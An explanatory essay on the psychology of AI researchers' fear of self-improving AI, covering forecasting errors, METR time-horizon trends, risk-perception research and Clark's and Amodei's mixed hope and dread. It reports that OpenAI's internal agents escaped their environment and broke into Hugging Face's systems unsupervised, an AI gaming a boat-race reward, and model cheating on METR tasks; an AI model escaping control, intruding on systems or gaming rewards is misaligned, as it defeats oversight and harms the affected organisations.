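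One possible explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph that grew exponentially, and asked them to continue it by intuition. People guessed far too low, and it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found a similar error in March 2020, when Americans tended to think coronavirus cases were growing in a straight line. In their experiments, warning people about the mistake did improve their estimates.

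None of these people were AI researchers, and the participants in the 1975 experiments were guessing by eye. Someone with METR's chart can count doublings instead. Ajeya Cotra did this carefully, and the resulting forecast was still too low. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The trend seemed to be speeding up, so Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be below about 40. Seven weeks later METR had already measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast felt "much too conservative".

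Cotra had accounted for exponential growth, but the doubling time had shortened, and projecting a past average forward gives too low an estimate while that is happening. Cotra also warned that the new measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so part of the jump could have been noise. But by November the reported figure was around a working week, close to the top of the January range.

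The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are more puzzling. The 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours in April, and the experts forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which implied roughly one doubling every seven months. But they didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. At the rate they forecast for 2026, it would get there in 2027. Even linear growth, with the same number of hours added each month, would get it there in 2028, so the typical expert expected growth to be slower than linear. Many of them may have had obstacles in mind, and the panel's economists and policy researchers might not follow METR closely. The experts may also have answered the two questions separately and never checked whether the answers fit together.

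Misjudged exponential growth explains at most part of Chan and Rahtz's surprise. Nobody has tested AI researchers the way Wagenaar and Sagaria tested their participants. A faster trend explains some of the surprise, and some may come more from seeing predictions come true than from the predictions themselves.

### Believing now what one expects to believe later

In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses people who expect AI to improve quickly but aren't very worried, then become much more worried when it does. The increase makes sense if the new AI is better than they expected, but if it is about as good as expected, they should have been that worried already.

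The argument depends on a rule of probability. If a person trusts their own future judgement, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone is 80% sure that in two years they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Then they must put it at 40% or more today, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 even if their worry falls to zero in the remaining cases. In Carlsmith's version, the person would still give catastrophe a 10% chance if AI turned out less impressive, for a total of 42%. But the same person, asked today with nothing frightening in view, might well answer 10%.

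It follows that people should see at most a 50% chance that their probability for an event will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 5% chance, as many did in the AI Impacts survey, should therefore think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%. If they expect the next few models to raise it to 10% or more, their 5% is too low.

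Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. Together these imply that if such AI arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. But when he imagined actually facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than that.

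The rule allows people to predict that they will become more worried. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile on will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. They can expect this rise in advance, but they can't expect a jump to 50% unless they learn something new about the waterfall's size.

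One objection is that fear felt up close may be less reliable than a judgement made from a distance. Carlsmith concedes this for people with a fear of flying, who know they will overestimate the risk of a crash once on the plane and shouldn't adjust their estimate beforehand. He trusts his future self more about AI, because he will have seen much more of it by then. Other people might reasonably decide differently, and the rule doesn't help them choose which judgement to trust.

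Applied to Stephanie Chan's comment, the rule suggests that the predictions should have risen more after each surprise. Surprises should come in both directions, so a long run of faster-than-expected progress is a sign that forecasts are consistently too low, though a few such surprises in a row could still be bad luck. Chan was surprised by the speed of progress, which is different from learning that AI is more dangerous.

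### The incident that made one person feel it

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013. He came to accept the argument, but for years it did not feel real to him. He could picture burnt cities when he thought of nuclear war, but had no comparable picture of an AI catastrophe. When he asked a colleague how to imagine the AI killing people, the colleague said "whirling knives". He describes this as a difference between his head and his gut. When he tried one of the new language models in 2023, he had expected it to be good, but still felt surprised in his gut.

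He thinks gut feeling is a poor guide for this, since it has trouble with unfamiliar things that haven't happened yet. Grace told him that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Gut feeling can also mislead people after the event. When an AI does something they once expected to find alarming, it can feel ordinary because they are sitting in the same flat with the same back pain.

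In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Field, no person was overseeing them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a September post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the news affected its writer. The writer works for an AI safety organisation, helps make videos about AI safety, and had read the arguments for years. They had put their p(doom) at between 5% and 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and had thought the idea of an AI breaking out of a lab during an evaluation was ridiculous.

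After the incident they felt "scared, and freaked out". They wrote that its vividness had removed their belief that what had never happened never would, which had been "acting as a kind of protective emotional buffer". They also found this calming, because they no longer had to reconcile an argument for worry with a feeling that everything would stay normal. One reader replied that METR's report on Anthropic, a heavily redacted technical assessment, had been enough to do the same for them.

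This is close to Carlsmith's description of feeling catching up with belief, but the author's beliefs changed too. They now took timelines of six months to two years much more seriously, thought worse of the companies, and considered a serious loss of control the default outcome unless society responded. They still thought society would more likely than not avoid it. The author also admits to lacking technical understanding. The post is good evidence that an event can have this effect on someone who already knew the arguments, but it can't show how often this happens to people who build the models.

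Not everyone thinks the incident justified a change of mind. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued that it was evidence of poor security, not of approaching superintelligence. In the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) objected to the phrase "rogue model" because it moves the blame from a company to its product. They may be right that a vivid event can feel like more evidence than it is. But poor security at a company that is trying to automate AI research is also a reason for unease, and OpenAI's conduct alarmed the post's author as much as the agents did.

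Lab employees see concrete events like this more often than other people do, though most are less dramatic. One former lab employee told Field and colleagues that the main difference between labs and universities was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People in the labs remember what the models were like two years ago and which arguments for an imminent slowdown turned out to be false. This could be why they feel the trend more strongly than outsiders do. But some interviewees acknowledged that people who already believed in fast progress were also more likely to join a lab.

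### Why a later date may not be much comfort

Researchers' timelines differ by decades, but even those with late dates may be uneasy. A median is only the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and a good part of the probability can lie much earlier.

The simplest assumption is that the change has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. If the median is m years away, the chance that it arrives within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m). For a person whose median is 3 years, the chance within three years is 50%. For a second person, whose median is 15 years, it is 1 − 2^(−0.2), or about 13%. The second person's date is five times as far away, but their chance for the next three years is still about a quarter of the first person's.

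Even a 13% chance that the change comes within three years is high if the change might end badly. If both people think catastrophe is 10% likely once the change comes, the first person, who sees a 50% chance of it coming in that time, faces a 5% risk of catastrophe from it, and the second faces a 1.3% risk. If the second person instead thinks catastrophe is 40% likely, their risk is 5.2%, slightly higher than the first person's. Two researchers who disagree about dates can therefore have equally good reasons to be uneasy.

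A constant yearly chance is a debatable assumption, though. Someone who thinks AI still needs two or three major discoveries will put very little probability on the next few years and more on later ones. The panel's answers lean slightly this way. Besides the median of 2050, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, if it comes before 2100 at all, while a constant yearly chance with the same median would put the 25% mark around 2036. A late median still leaves room for worry about the near future, but a particular researcher may have good reasons to be calm about it.

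### Whether the trend will bend

Many researchers doubt that the trend will continue as far as automated AI research. In 16 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees mentioned a constraint that might slow the trend or change its course. Eleven mentioned computing power, which some considered a solvable engineering problem and others a physical limit. Five mentioned data. One lab scientist saw no necessary limit to self-improvement "other than maybe data".

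Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce as many ideas as anyone wants. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas. Field adds that developers have little to train a model on, because there is no set of correct answers for this skill.

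In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because growth in the time horizon shows no sign of slowing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as METR explains, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it would level off. So the trend could slow next year even though the present data show no sign of it.

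A moderate slowdown in the trend would not change the dates much. Going from 40 hours to 160, about a working month, requires two doublings. That would take eight months at four months per doubling, or 14 if the doubling time went back to seven. Someone frightened by the eight-month schedule probably would not be much reassured by the 14-month one.

Part of the past growth may have been easier than the chart suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be careful with the trend up to about 2024, but it doesn't explain away the growth since GPT-5, which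 has all been above 30 minutes.

The sceptics have better evidence for another claim, that the line may keep rising without AI becoming able to do research on its own. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. It works best when a program can check the answer, and METR's original tasks were of this sort. For the November 2026 update, METR added tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

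METR had seen signs of this earlier in the year. In June, it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. But on an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. After testing Mythos 5.2 in September, METR called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's test, in which two models failed to match a technique people had recently invented, is consistent with these findings.

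Data from real work inside the labs also show shorter time horizons than the trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the most capable models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

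Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of a researcher's job. Whether it shows a slowdown is less clear, because four months is a short period and the tasks people give AI may get harder as AI improves. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which would mean the trend is getting steeper, although EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the cause remains uncertain. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, where the answer matters most, because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

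## Why uncertainty and lack of control are frightening in themselves

A person could expect AI to start improving itself in a certain year and still feel calm. Many people fear flying more than driving, even when they know driving is more dangerous, so their fear must depend on something besides the likely number of deaths. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what else makes people afraid, and two of their answers, uncertainty and lack of control, fit self-improving AI fairly well. But most of the evidence comes from people facing nuclear power or electric shocks, so applying it to AI researchers is an inference.

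### What makes a hazard dreadful

This research grew out of disputes over nuclear power, which much of the public considered far riskier than nuclear experts did. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts, students and members of two civic clubs to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on all nine. Slovic (1987) presented such studies in *Perception of risk* as a way to understand and anticipate how the public responds to hazards.

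The ratings tend to go together. For example, people who call a hazard uncontrollable usually call it catastrophic too. Slovic could therefore summarise the ratings with two dimensions, dread and the unknown. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes dread as how uncontrollable, catastrophic and frightening a hazard seems. It describes the unknown as how new, unobservable and poorly understood the hazard seems, and how long its harm takes to appear. Slovic also counted involuntary exposure towards dread. Dread in this sense describes a hazard and not a person's state of mind. It is a slightly circular explanation of fear, because it is partly based on ratings of how much people dread the hazard.

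Field and colleagues didn't ask their interviewees to fill in these scales, but much of what the interviewees described fits under dread, including the common fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One professor predicted that once AI could carry out whole research projects, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". Some doubted that rules would restore control, and a frontier-lab researcher thought verifying that companies were respecting agreed limits would be "a nightmare". Everyone outside the labs also faces the risk without having chosen it.

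The lab scientist who said that METR's chart could help predict when research would be automated couldn't picture what would come afterward. The scientist compared the singularity, an older name for a runaway intelligence explosion, to an "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. "I just, like, can't see what it looks like," the scientist said of having built something that improves itself so quickly.

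Much of the development of self-improving AI may also happen out of public view. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected the labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits on what AI may do, and several of them raised it unprompted. Transparency would make the hazard easier to observe, even if it gave nobody more control over it.

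But self-improving AI isn't equally unknown to everyone. It is hardly new to someone who has worked with coding agents every day for a year. Another lab scientist objected to the idea that it doesn't exist today and will suddenly start working one day, saying it seemed "much more gradual".

### Differences between hazards and differences between people

Slovic's dimensions seemed to account for 60% or more of the variation in how risky people consider different hazards. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics objected that this figure came largely from averaging everyone's ratings before analysing them. If a hundred people rate the dangers of reactors and bicycles, some will rate everything as dangerous, some will answer carelessly, and a few will strongly favour reactors. Averaging mostly cancels out these differences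 and leaves a neat relationship between dread and risk. The dimensions explain only about 20% of the variation in individual answers.

Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, found that adding "unnatural risk", the feeling that a technology tampers with nature, considerably improves the explanation of perceived risk. He also thought dread is probably a result of judging something risky, not a cause of that judgment. A researcher who has concluded that self-improving AI could kill everyone will naturally dread it, but that dread doesn't explain the conclusion.

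Defenders of Slovic's approach replied that the critics had changed the question. According to *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), averaging does inflate these relationships, but most studies that avoided it also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Slovic wanted to know why people consider reactors riskier than bicycles, while his critics were explaining why some people consider reactors riskier than others do. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop to 20% is due to averaging. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the classic factors explain more about individuals than anyone had thought. However, the factors are not universal, since *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that American ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them did not always group into dread and the unknown.

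Slovic's dimensions therefore probably help explain why researchers worry more about self-improving AI than about, say, biased hiring software. They are less useful for explaining why one researcher worries about self-improving AI and a colleague doesn't.

Sjöberg found that nuclear experts judged the risks of nuclear power to be much lower than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food experts gave lower ratings only to the food risks they were responsible for. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, calls the gap between experts and the public drastic for risks that experts manage themselves. If AI followed this pattern, people at frontier labs would be among the calmest about self-improving AI. But the interviewees who expressed little concern about it were largely academics. This suggests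 that AI may be an exception, though worried lab employees may also have been more willing to give an interview.

### Why 5% and 40% can feel alike

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people judge how likely and how bad a risk is, and also have feelings about it. The judgement and the feelings influence each other, but the judgement takes probability into account, while the feelings depend more on how vividly people can picture the outcome and how near it is. People picture a disaster in much the same way whether its chance is 5% or 40%.

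Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a brief but painful electric shock. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. If the amounts rose evenly in between, going from a 5% chance to a 40% chance would add about $6 for the loss but only about $1 for the shock. If dread of AI works like fear of the shock, a researcher with a p(doom) of 5% may feel almost as bad as one with 40%.

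The evidence is mixed. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated a related experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee that used an attractive prize instead of a shock. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the replication as failed, with a small effect opposite to the one predicted. The experiment doesn't test fear directly, but it is relevant because Loewenstein and colleagues had applied the same explanation to hope. They also cite several older experiments in which people waited through a countdown, knowing the probability of a shock at the end. Stronger shocks produced more bodily arousal, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero.

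Vividness can affect how people respond to a risk even when it logically shouldn't. People have offered to pay more for flight insurance that covers death from terrorism than for insurance that covers death from any cause, which includes terrorism. For years, Carlsmith felt little about the prospect of an AI catastrophe. This fits the theory, since he could picture a nuclear war but not an AI catastrophe.

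Fear also tends to grow as an event approaches, even if people's estimate of the risk stays the same. In one study, students were offered $1 to tell a joke in front of a class the following week, and could change their minds when the time came. Six of the nine who had volunteered backed out, and none of the 49 who had declined decided to take part. A researcher could likewise become more frightened between now and 2028 without learning anything new about AI.

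But the theory can also predict that people will feel too little fear. People learn to fear snakes and heights very easily but are slow to fear cars and cigarettes, which did not exist for most of human evolution. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that feelings may lag behind judgement for other unfamiliar risks, such as global warming, and AI is at least as unfamiliar. The theory therefore fits both a researcher terrified by a 5% risk and one untroubled by a 40% risk, so neither is strong evidence for it.

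### When a shock is as likely as not

A later experiment found that probability does matter, though not in the obvious way. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 volunteers play a guessing game for 320 rounds. In each round they saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they got a painful shock to the hand, even if they had guessed correctly. The chance of a snake under a given rock ranged from 10% to 90% and changed without notice every 26 to 38 rounds, so the volunteers had to keep re-estimating it. Every few rounds they rated how stressed they felt. The team also recorded pupil size in 22 volunteers and got usable measurements of skin conductance, which rises with sweating, from 37.

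From each volunteer's guesses, the team estimated what that person believed about the odds at each moment. If someone thinks the chance of a shock is p, their uncertainty about the next round is

U = p × (1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is 0.09 when the probability of a shock is 10%, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. Stress ratings, pupil size and skin conductance all rose and fell with it, so on average the volunteers were more stressed when the chance of a shock was about even than when they could be fairly sure of getting one. The effect was modest. The difference between rounds of high and low uncertainty accounted for about 5% of the variation in pupil size and 10% in skin conductance.

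The experiment cannot show that a possible shock is more stressful than a certain one, because the odds of a shock never went above 90%. *Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017) did make that comparison. One signal always preceded a shock, another did so half the time, and a third meant that no shock would come. Participants reported more anxiety with the 50% signal than with the 100% signal. But a 1975 experiment found no difference in heart rate between a 50% and a 100% chance of a shock, so the result may depend on what experimenters measure.

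Loewenstein's theory and this experiment make different predictions about researchers. If feelings don't depend on probability, p(doom)s of 5% and 40% should feel alike. If stress follows p × (1 − p), a researcher at 40% should be more stressed than one at 5%, with about five times as much uncertainty (0.24 against 0.0475), and Yampolskiy, at 99%, should hardly be stressed at all. That last prediction is hard to believe. The formula describes stress about a shock of fixed strength that the person will get over quickly, and it probably doesn't hold when the harm is human extinction.

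De Berker and colleagues distinguished three kinds of uncertainty and illustrated them with a football season. Irreducible uncertainty is the chance that a good team loses to a lucky shot. Estimation uncertainty is not knowing how good the team is after a summer of new signings. Volatility uncertainty arises when the team's quality may change, as when the club might sack its manager at any time. Only irreducible uncertainty, the kind in the formula, predicted how stressed the volunteers said they were. Researchers who think about self-improving AI mostly face the other two kinds, since they don't know the odds and the odds may change with the next model or law. So the experiment is weaker support than it seems for the idea that not knowing the odds is frightening. But someone with no idea of the odds may settle on something near 50%, which is where the volunteers felt worst.

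### The cost of waiting

Waiting can be unpleasant even when the outcome is certain. Berns and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for an electric shock, and also let them choose between shocks of different strengths after different delays. Some people disliked waiting so much that they chose a stronger shock over a longer wait. Even when there was nothing to choose, activity in parts of the brain's pain network rose at a different rate in these "extreme dreaders" than in the milder ones as they waited.

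Such people are not rare. In a 2013 follow-up, *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, 26 of 33 participants preferred to have the same pain sooner and would accept more of it to get it over with. The pattern was similar when participants made choices about imaginary dental appointments. The preference for getting it over with became stronger as the delay grew, but then levelled off. The model that fitted best assumes that dread increases exponentially as the pain approaches, and that people add up all the dread they expect to feel on the way. One way to write the total is

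D = (α/k) × (1 − e^(−kT))

Here T is the length of the wait, k is how quickly dread fades with distance, and α is how much weight a person gives to dread. If, for illustration, dread halves with every extra year of distance, a two-year wait produces 75% of the largest possible total dread and a ten-year wait produces almost all of it. The ten-year wait is therefore only about a third worse.

Slovic used "dread" for a property of hazards, but here it has the sense used in experiments on waiting. *Social discounting of pain* explains that in those experiments it can mean the feeling of anticipation, how bad people judge the wait to be, or both. Somebody who lies awake over the March 2028 date has dread in this sense.

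Most of the AI researchers who are most frightened seem to want self-improving AI to come later, like the safety researchers in Field's survey who were in no hurry for AGI. The most frightened participants in the laboratory instead wanted their shock as soon as possible, to end the suspense. The difference is probably that the shock was coming anyway, so waiting gained them nothing, while a delay in AI may give people time to make a catastrophe less likely. A delay might also keep researchers in suspense for longer, so that the policy they support makes their own lives worse for a while.

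### People who find uncertainty harder to bear

Some people find it much harder than others not to know what will happen. Psychologists call this trait intolerance of uncertainty and measure it with questionnaires. Part of the disagreement between calm and frightened AI researchers may come from this trait and have little to do with AI.

De Berker and colleagues gave 43 of their volunteers such a questionnaire. Those who scored as less able to tolerate uncertainty tended to have smaller pupils, which would suggest a weaker bodily reaction. The pupil data came from only 22 people, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people who say they hate uncertainty also react to it more strongly.

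The volunteers who reported more stress in their daily lives guessed as if they believed the odds were less stable (a correlation of 0.39). Stress may make people expect instability, or an unstable life may cause both. Work at a frontier lab, where the tools and forecasts change every few months, could plausibly cause both in people who were not especially anxious when they arrived.

Anxious people also tend to notice threats more readily and interpret ambiguous situations as threatening, according to research that Loewenstein and colleagues review. The evidence on AI is often ambiguous. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. A calm person could conclude that the measurement had failed, while an anxious person could conclude that the model was both very capable and dishonest.

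But sensitivity to uncertainty may be useful. In the rock-and-snake game, volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely tended to be better at predicting the snakes. The correlation with performance was 0.37 for stress ratings and 0.62 for pupil size. De Berker and colleagues take this as a sign that stress may help people learn in a threatening environment. However, the volunteers found out within seconds whether they were right. A researcher who worries about an intelligence explosion can go for years without comparable feedback, so the worry may teach them very little in that time.

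### From shocks to AI research

The volunteers in de Berker's experiment knew exactly what they were afraid of. They had already received dozens of shocks while the team found a level that was painful for each person, and then a sample at that level. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. On Slovic's account, that unfamiliarity should make it more frightening, but if feelings depend on vivid mental images, it should make it less frightening. Both may be true of the same person, who feels nothing most of the time and then panics after reading about an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

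Duration is another difference. De Berker and colleagues cautioned that lasting stress may not behave like the brief stress they studied. A volunteer's fear rises and falls within a session, while a lab employee may carry the same worry for several years. People can get used to a worry over that time, but it can also wear them out.

The most important difference may be control. In classic experiments, rats that could predict or control the timing of electric shocks showed weaker stress responses. De Berker's volunteers could earn five pence for a correct guess but could not avoid a shock. AI researchers have more influence, since they chose their work and may be able to make a model safer. In Slovic's terms, this makes the risk more voluntary and more controllable for them than for the public. If control is what matters, they should be less frightened than an outsider with the same beliefs.

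How much this helps depends on what they can control. In a 1999 Swedish survey, Sjöberg found that people saw the dangers of information technology, such as computer viruses and credit-card fraud, mainly as a problem for others, because they thought they could protect themselves. With most other technologies, people rate the risk to themselves about as high as the risk to everyone else. Self-improving AI is more like nuclear power than a computer virus. An engineer at Anthropic may be able to delay a model that worries her, but she can't delay one at OpenAI or Google, or protect herself from an intelligence explosion. Unlike a volunteer in a shock experiment, who can stop the shocks by leaving, an engineer who resigns is still exposed to whatever the labs build and has less influence over it.

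## How hope and dread can exist in the same person

Uncertainty and lack of control help explain why researchers are afraid of self-improving AI, but many of them are also hopeful about it. Jack Clark of Anthropic described his own mixed feelings in a talk at a conference in Berkeley, California, in October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he called himself a "true technology optimist" and, shortly afterwards, "deeply afraid".

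### Clark's optimism and his fear

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Clark uses "optimist" in an unusual way. In the talk, technology pessimists think AGI is impossible. Technology optimists think that people can build it, that it will be confusing and powerful, and that it might arrive soon. This optimism is only about pace, so someone certain that AI would kill everyone in 2028 would still count as an optimist.

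Clark came to this view reluctantly. He is a former technology journalist who describes himself as a sceptic by temperament. But for a decade he watched models gain surprising new abilities as developers gave them more computing power, and by 2025 he saw no technical obstacles ahead. He recalled phoning Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right."

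His fear comes partly from the same observation. He thinks people grow these systems more than they build them, supplying the right conditions and getting a result more complex than anything they could have designed. This speeds up progress because nobody has to understand a new ability before it appears, but it is also frightening because nobody fully understands the ability afterwards.

An example from 2016 shows how closely hope and dread can be connected. Clark and Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI then, wrote about an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Because the training rewarded points, the AI never finished the race and instead steered the boat in circles to hit the same high-score target repeatedly, bouncing off walls and catching fire. Amodei said "I love this boat!" because it explained the safety problem so well, and Clark loved it too. Clark thinks today's language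 models have the same basic problem.

Another reason for his fear is that AI was beginning to help design its successors. He said it was not yet self-improving AI, but it was improving "bits of the next AI". A couple of years earlier it had only sped up programmers slightly, and a couple of years before that it had been useless for AI development. His argument is weaker on what such a system might want. He first says it will "surely" come to think about how it would like to be designed, then says only that he can't rule this out. The more cautious claim is easier to defend and is enough to justify some fear.

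Clark is also optimistic about alignment, though he warns that success isn't certain. So he expects AI to go very far, thinks people can probably get it to work for them, and fears they might fail, all without contradicting himself.

Near the end of the talk, Clark complained that a weekend of discussion had included little about how people felt. "But we all feel anxious! And excited! And worried!" he told the audience, and urged them to say so. He hadn't surveyed them, so this is better evidence of his own feelings than of theirs. His description of himself also varies, from "deeply afraid" in the middle of the talk to "a little frightened" at the end, where he also mentions joy. Either his fear changed as he spoke or he was using the words loosely.

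### Amodei's two essays

Amodei put most of his hope and most of his fear into separate essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, he imagined the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he compared to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If everything went right, it could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from 2026, uses the same definition of powerful AI. In it, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about if such a country suddenly appeared. He lists the AI having hostile goals, terrorists and others using it for destruction, dictators or companies using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change.

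In the later essay, Amodei sees danger in some of the things he had hoped for. He still hopes for much longer lives, for example, but now lists rapid advances in biology among the changes that could go very wrong. He also thinks the benefits make the dangers harder to manage, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that people struggle to restrain it at all.

Amodei found the later essay daunting to write, whereas the earlier one had felt like giving form to beautiful music he had been hearing in his head for years. But in 2024 he already thought most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be, and he described the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. In 2026 he still thought the odds were good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the labs, wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was "entirely consistent"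 with Amodei's earlier statements. If Amodei is right about the benefits, some of the fear follows from the hope, because people have more to lose when the future could be very good.

Self-improvement is much more prominent in the later essay. In 2024 it appeared in a footnote, where Amodei expected AI to help create more powerful AI but thought this would matter less than people imagined, because other things would limit progress. By 2026 he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, and he wrote that he could feel "the clock ticking down".

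### Feeling two things at once

In 1994 John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed that people evaluate things with two partly separate systems, one that responds to what is attractive and one that responds to threats. Often one becomes more active as the other becomes less active, but one can also change alone, or both can become more active together. Psychologists have often measured attitudes on a single scale from negative through neutral to positive, on which a person can't become more hopeful without becoming less afraid.

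Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, found that people in emotionally complicated situations can feel both at once. Other psychologists, including James Russell, thought that the two feelings exclude each other. Larsen and his colleagues surveyed some cinema-goers before and others after *Life Is Beautiful*, a film about a father who jokes to protect his son in a concentration camp. Of those going in, 10% felt both happy and sad, compared with 44% of those coming out. Among students, the share was 54% when they were moving out of their dormitories, compared with 16% on an ordinary day, and 50% on graduation day, compared with 20%.

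Larsen and colleagues first asked whether people felt happy at all, and only then how happy, so that nobody would use a low happiness score to report sadness. The film did not make people more likely to report feeling both calm and tense, so they were not just saying yes to everything.

Some of them may still have been switching quickly between the two feelings. Cacioppo and Berntson themselves expected strong mixed feelings to be unpleasant, unstable and often brief. In a classic experiment, rats in a runway that led to both food and an electric shock went back and forth before either approaching or staying away. Amodei's remarks about writing his essays suggest that his mood similarly depended on which future he was describing. A researcher could hold both evaluations for years but mostly feel one at a time.

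Feeling anxious and excited at once, as Clark said everyone did, is probably easier than feeling happy and sad at once. In Russell's own theory, excitement is the opposite of depression, and tension is the opposite of calm. Both excitement and tension are states of high arousal, and neither rules out the other. So Clark's claim is plausible whichever theory of happiness and sadness is correct.

### Measuring ambivalence

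To measure ambivalence, researchers usually ask people to rate their positive and negative reactions separately and then combine the two scores. A common formula, often named after the psychologist Dale Griffin, is

A = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive reaction and N is the strength of the negative one. The formula takes their average, which is high when the reactions are strong, and subtracts the gap between them. Somebody who scores 6 for hope and 5 for fear gets 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. With the same hope but a fear score of 1, the result is 3.5 − 5 = −1.5.

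Subtracting fear from hope would lose this information. Someone who scores 6 for hope and 5 for fear has a balance of +1, but so does someone who scores 2 and 1 and hardly cares about AI. The second person scores only 0.5 on the index.

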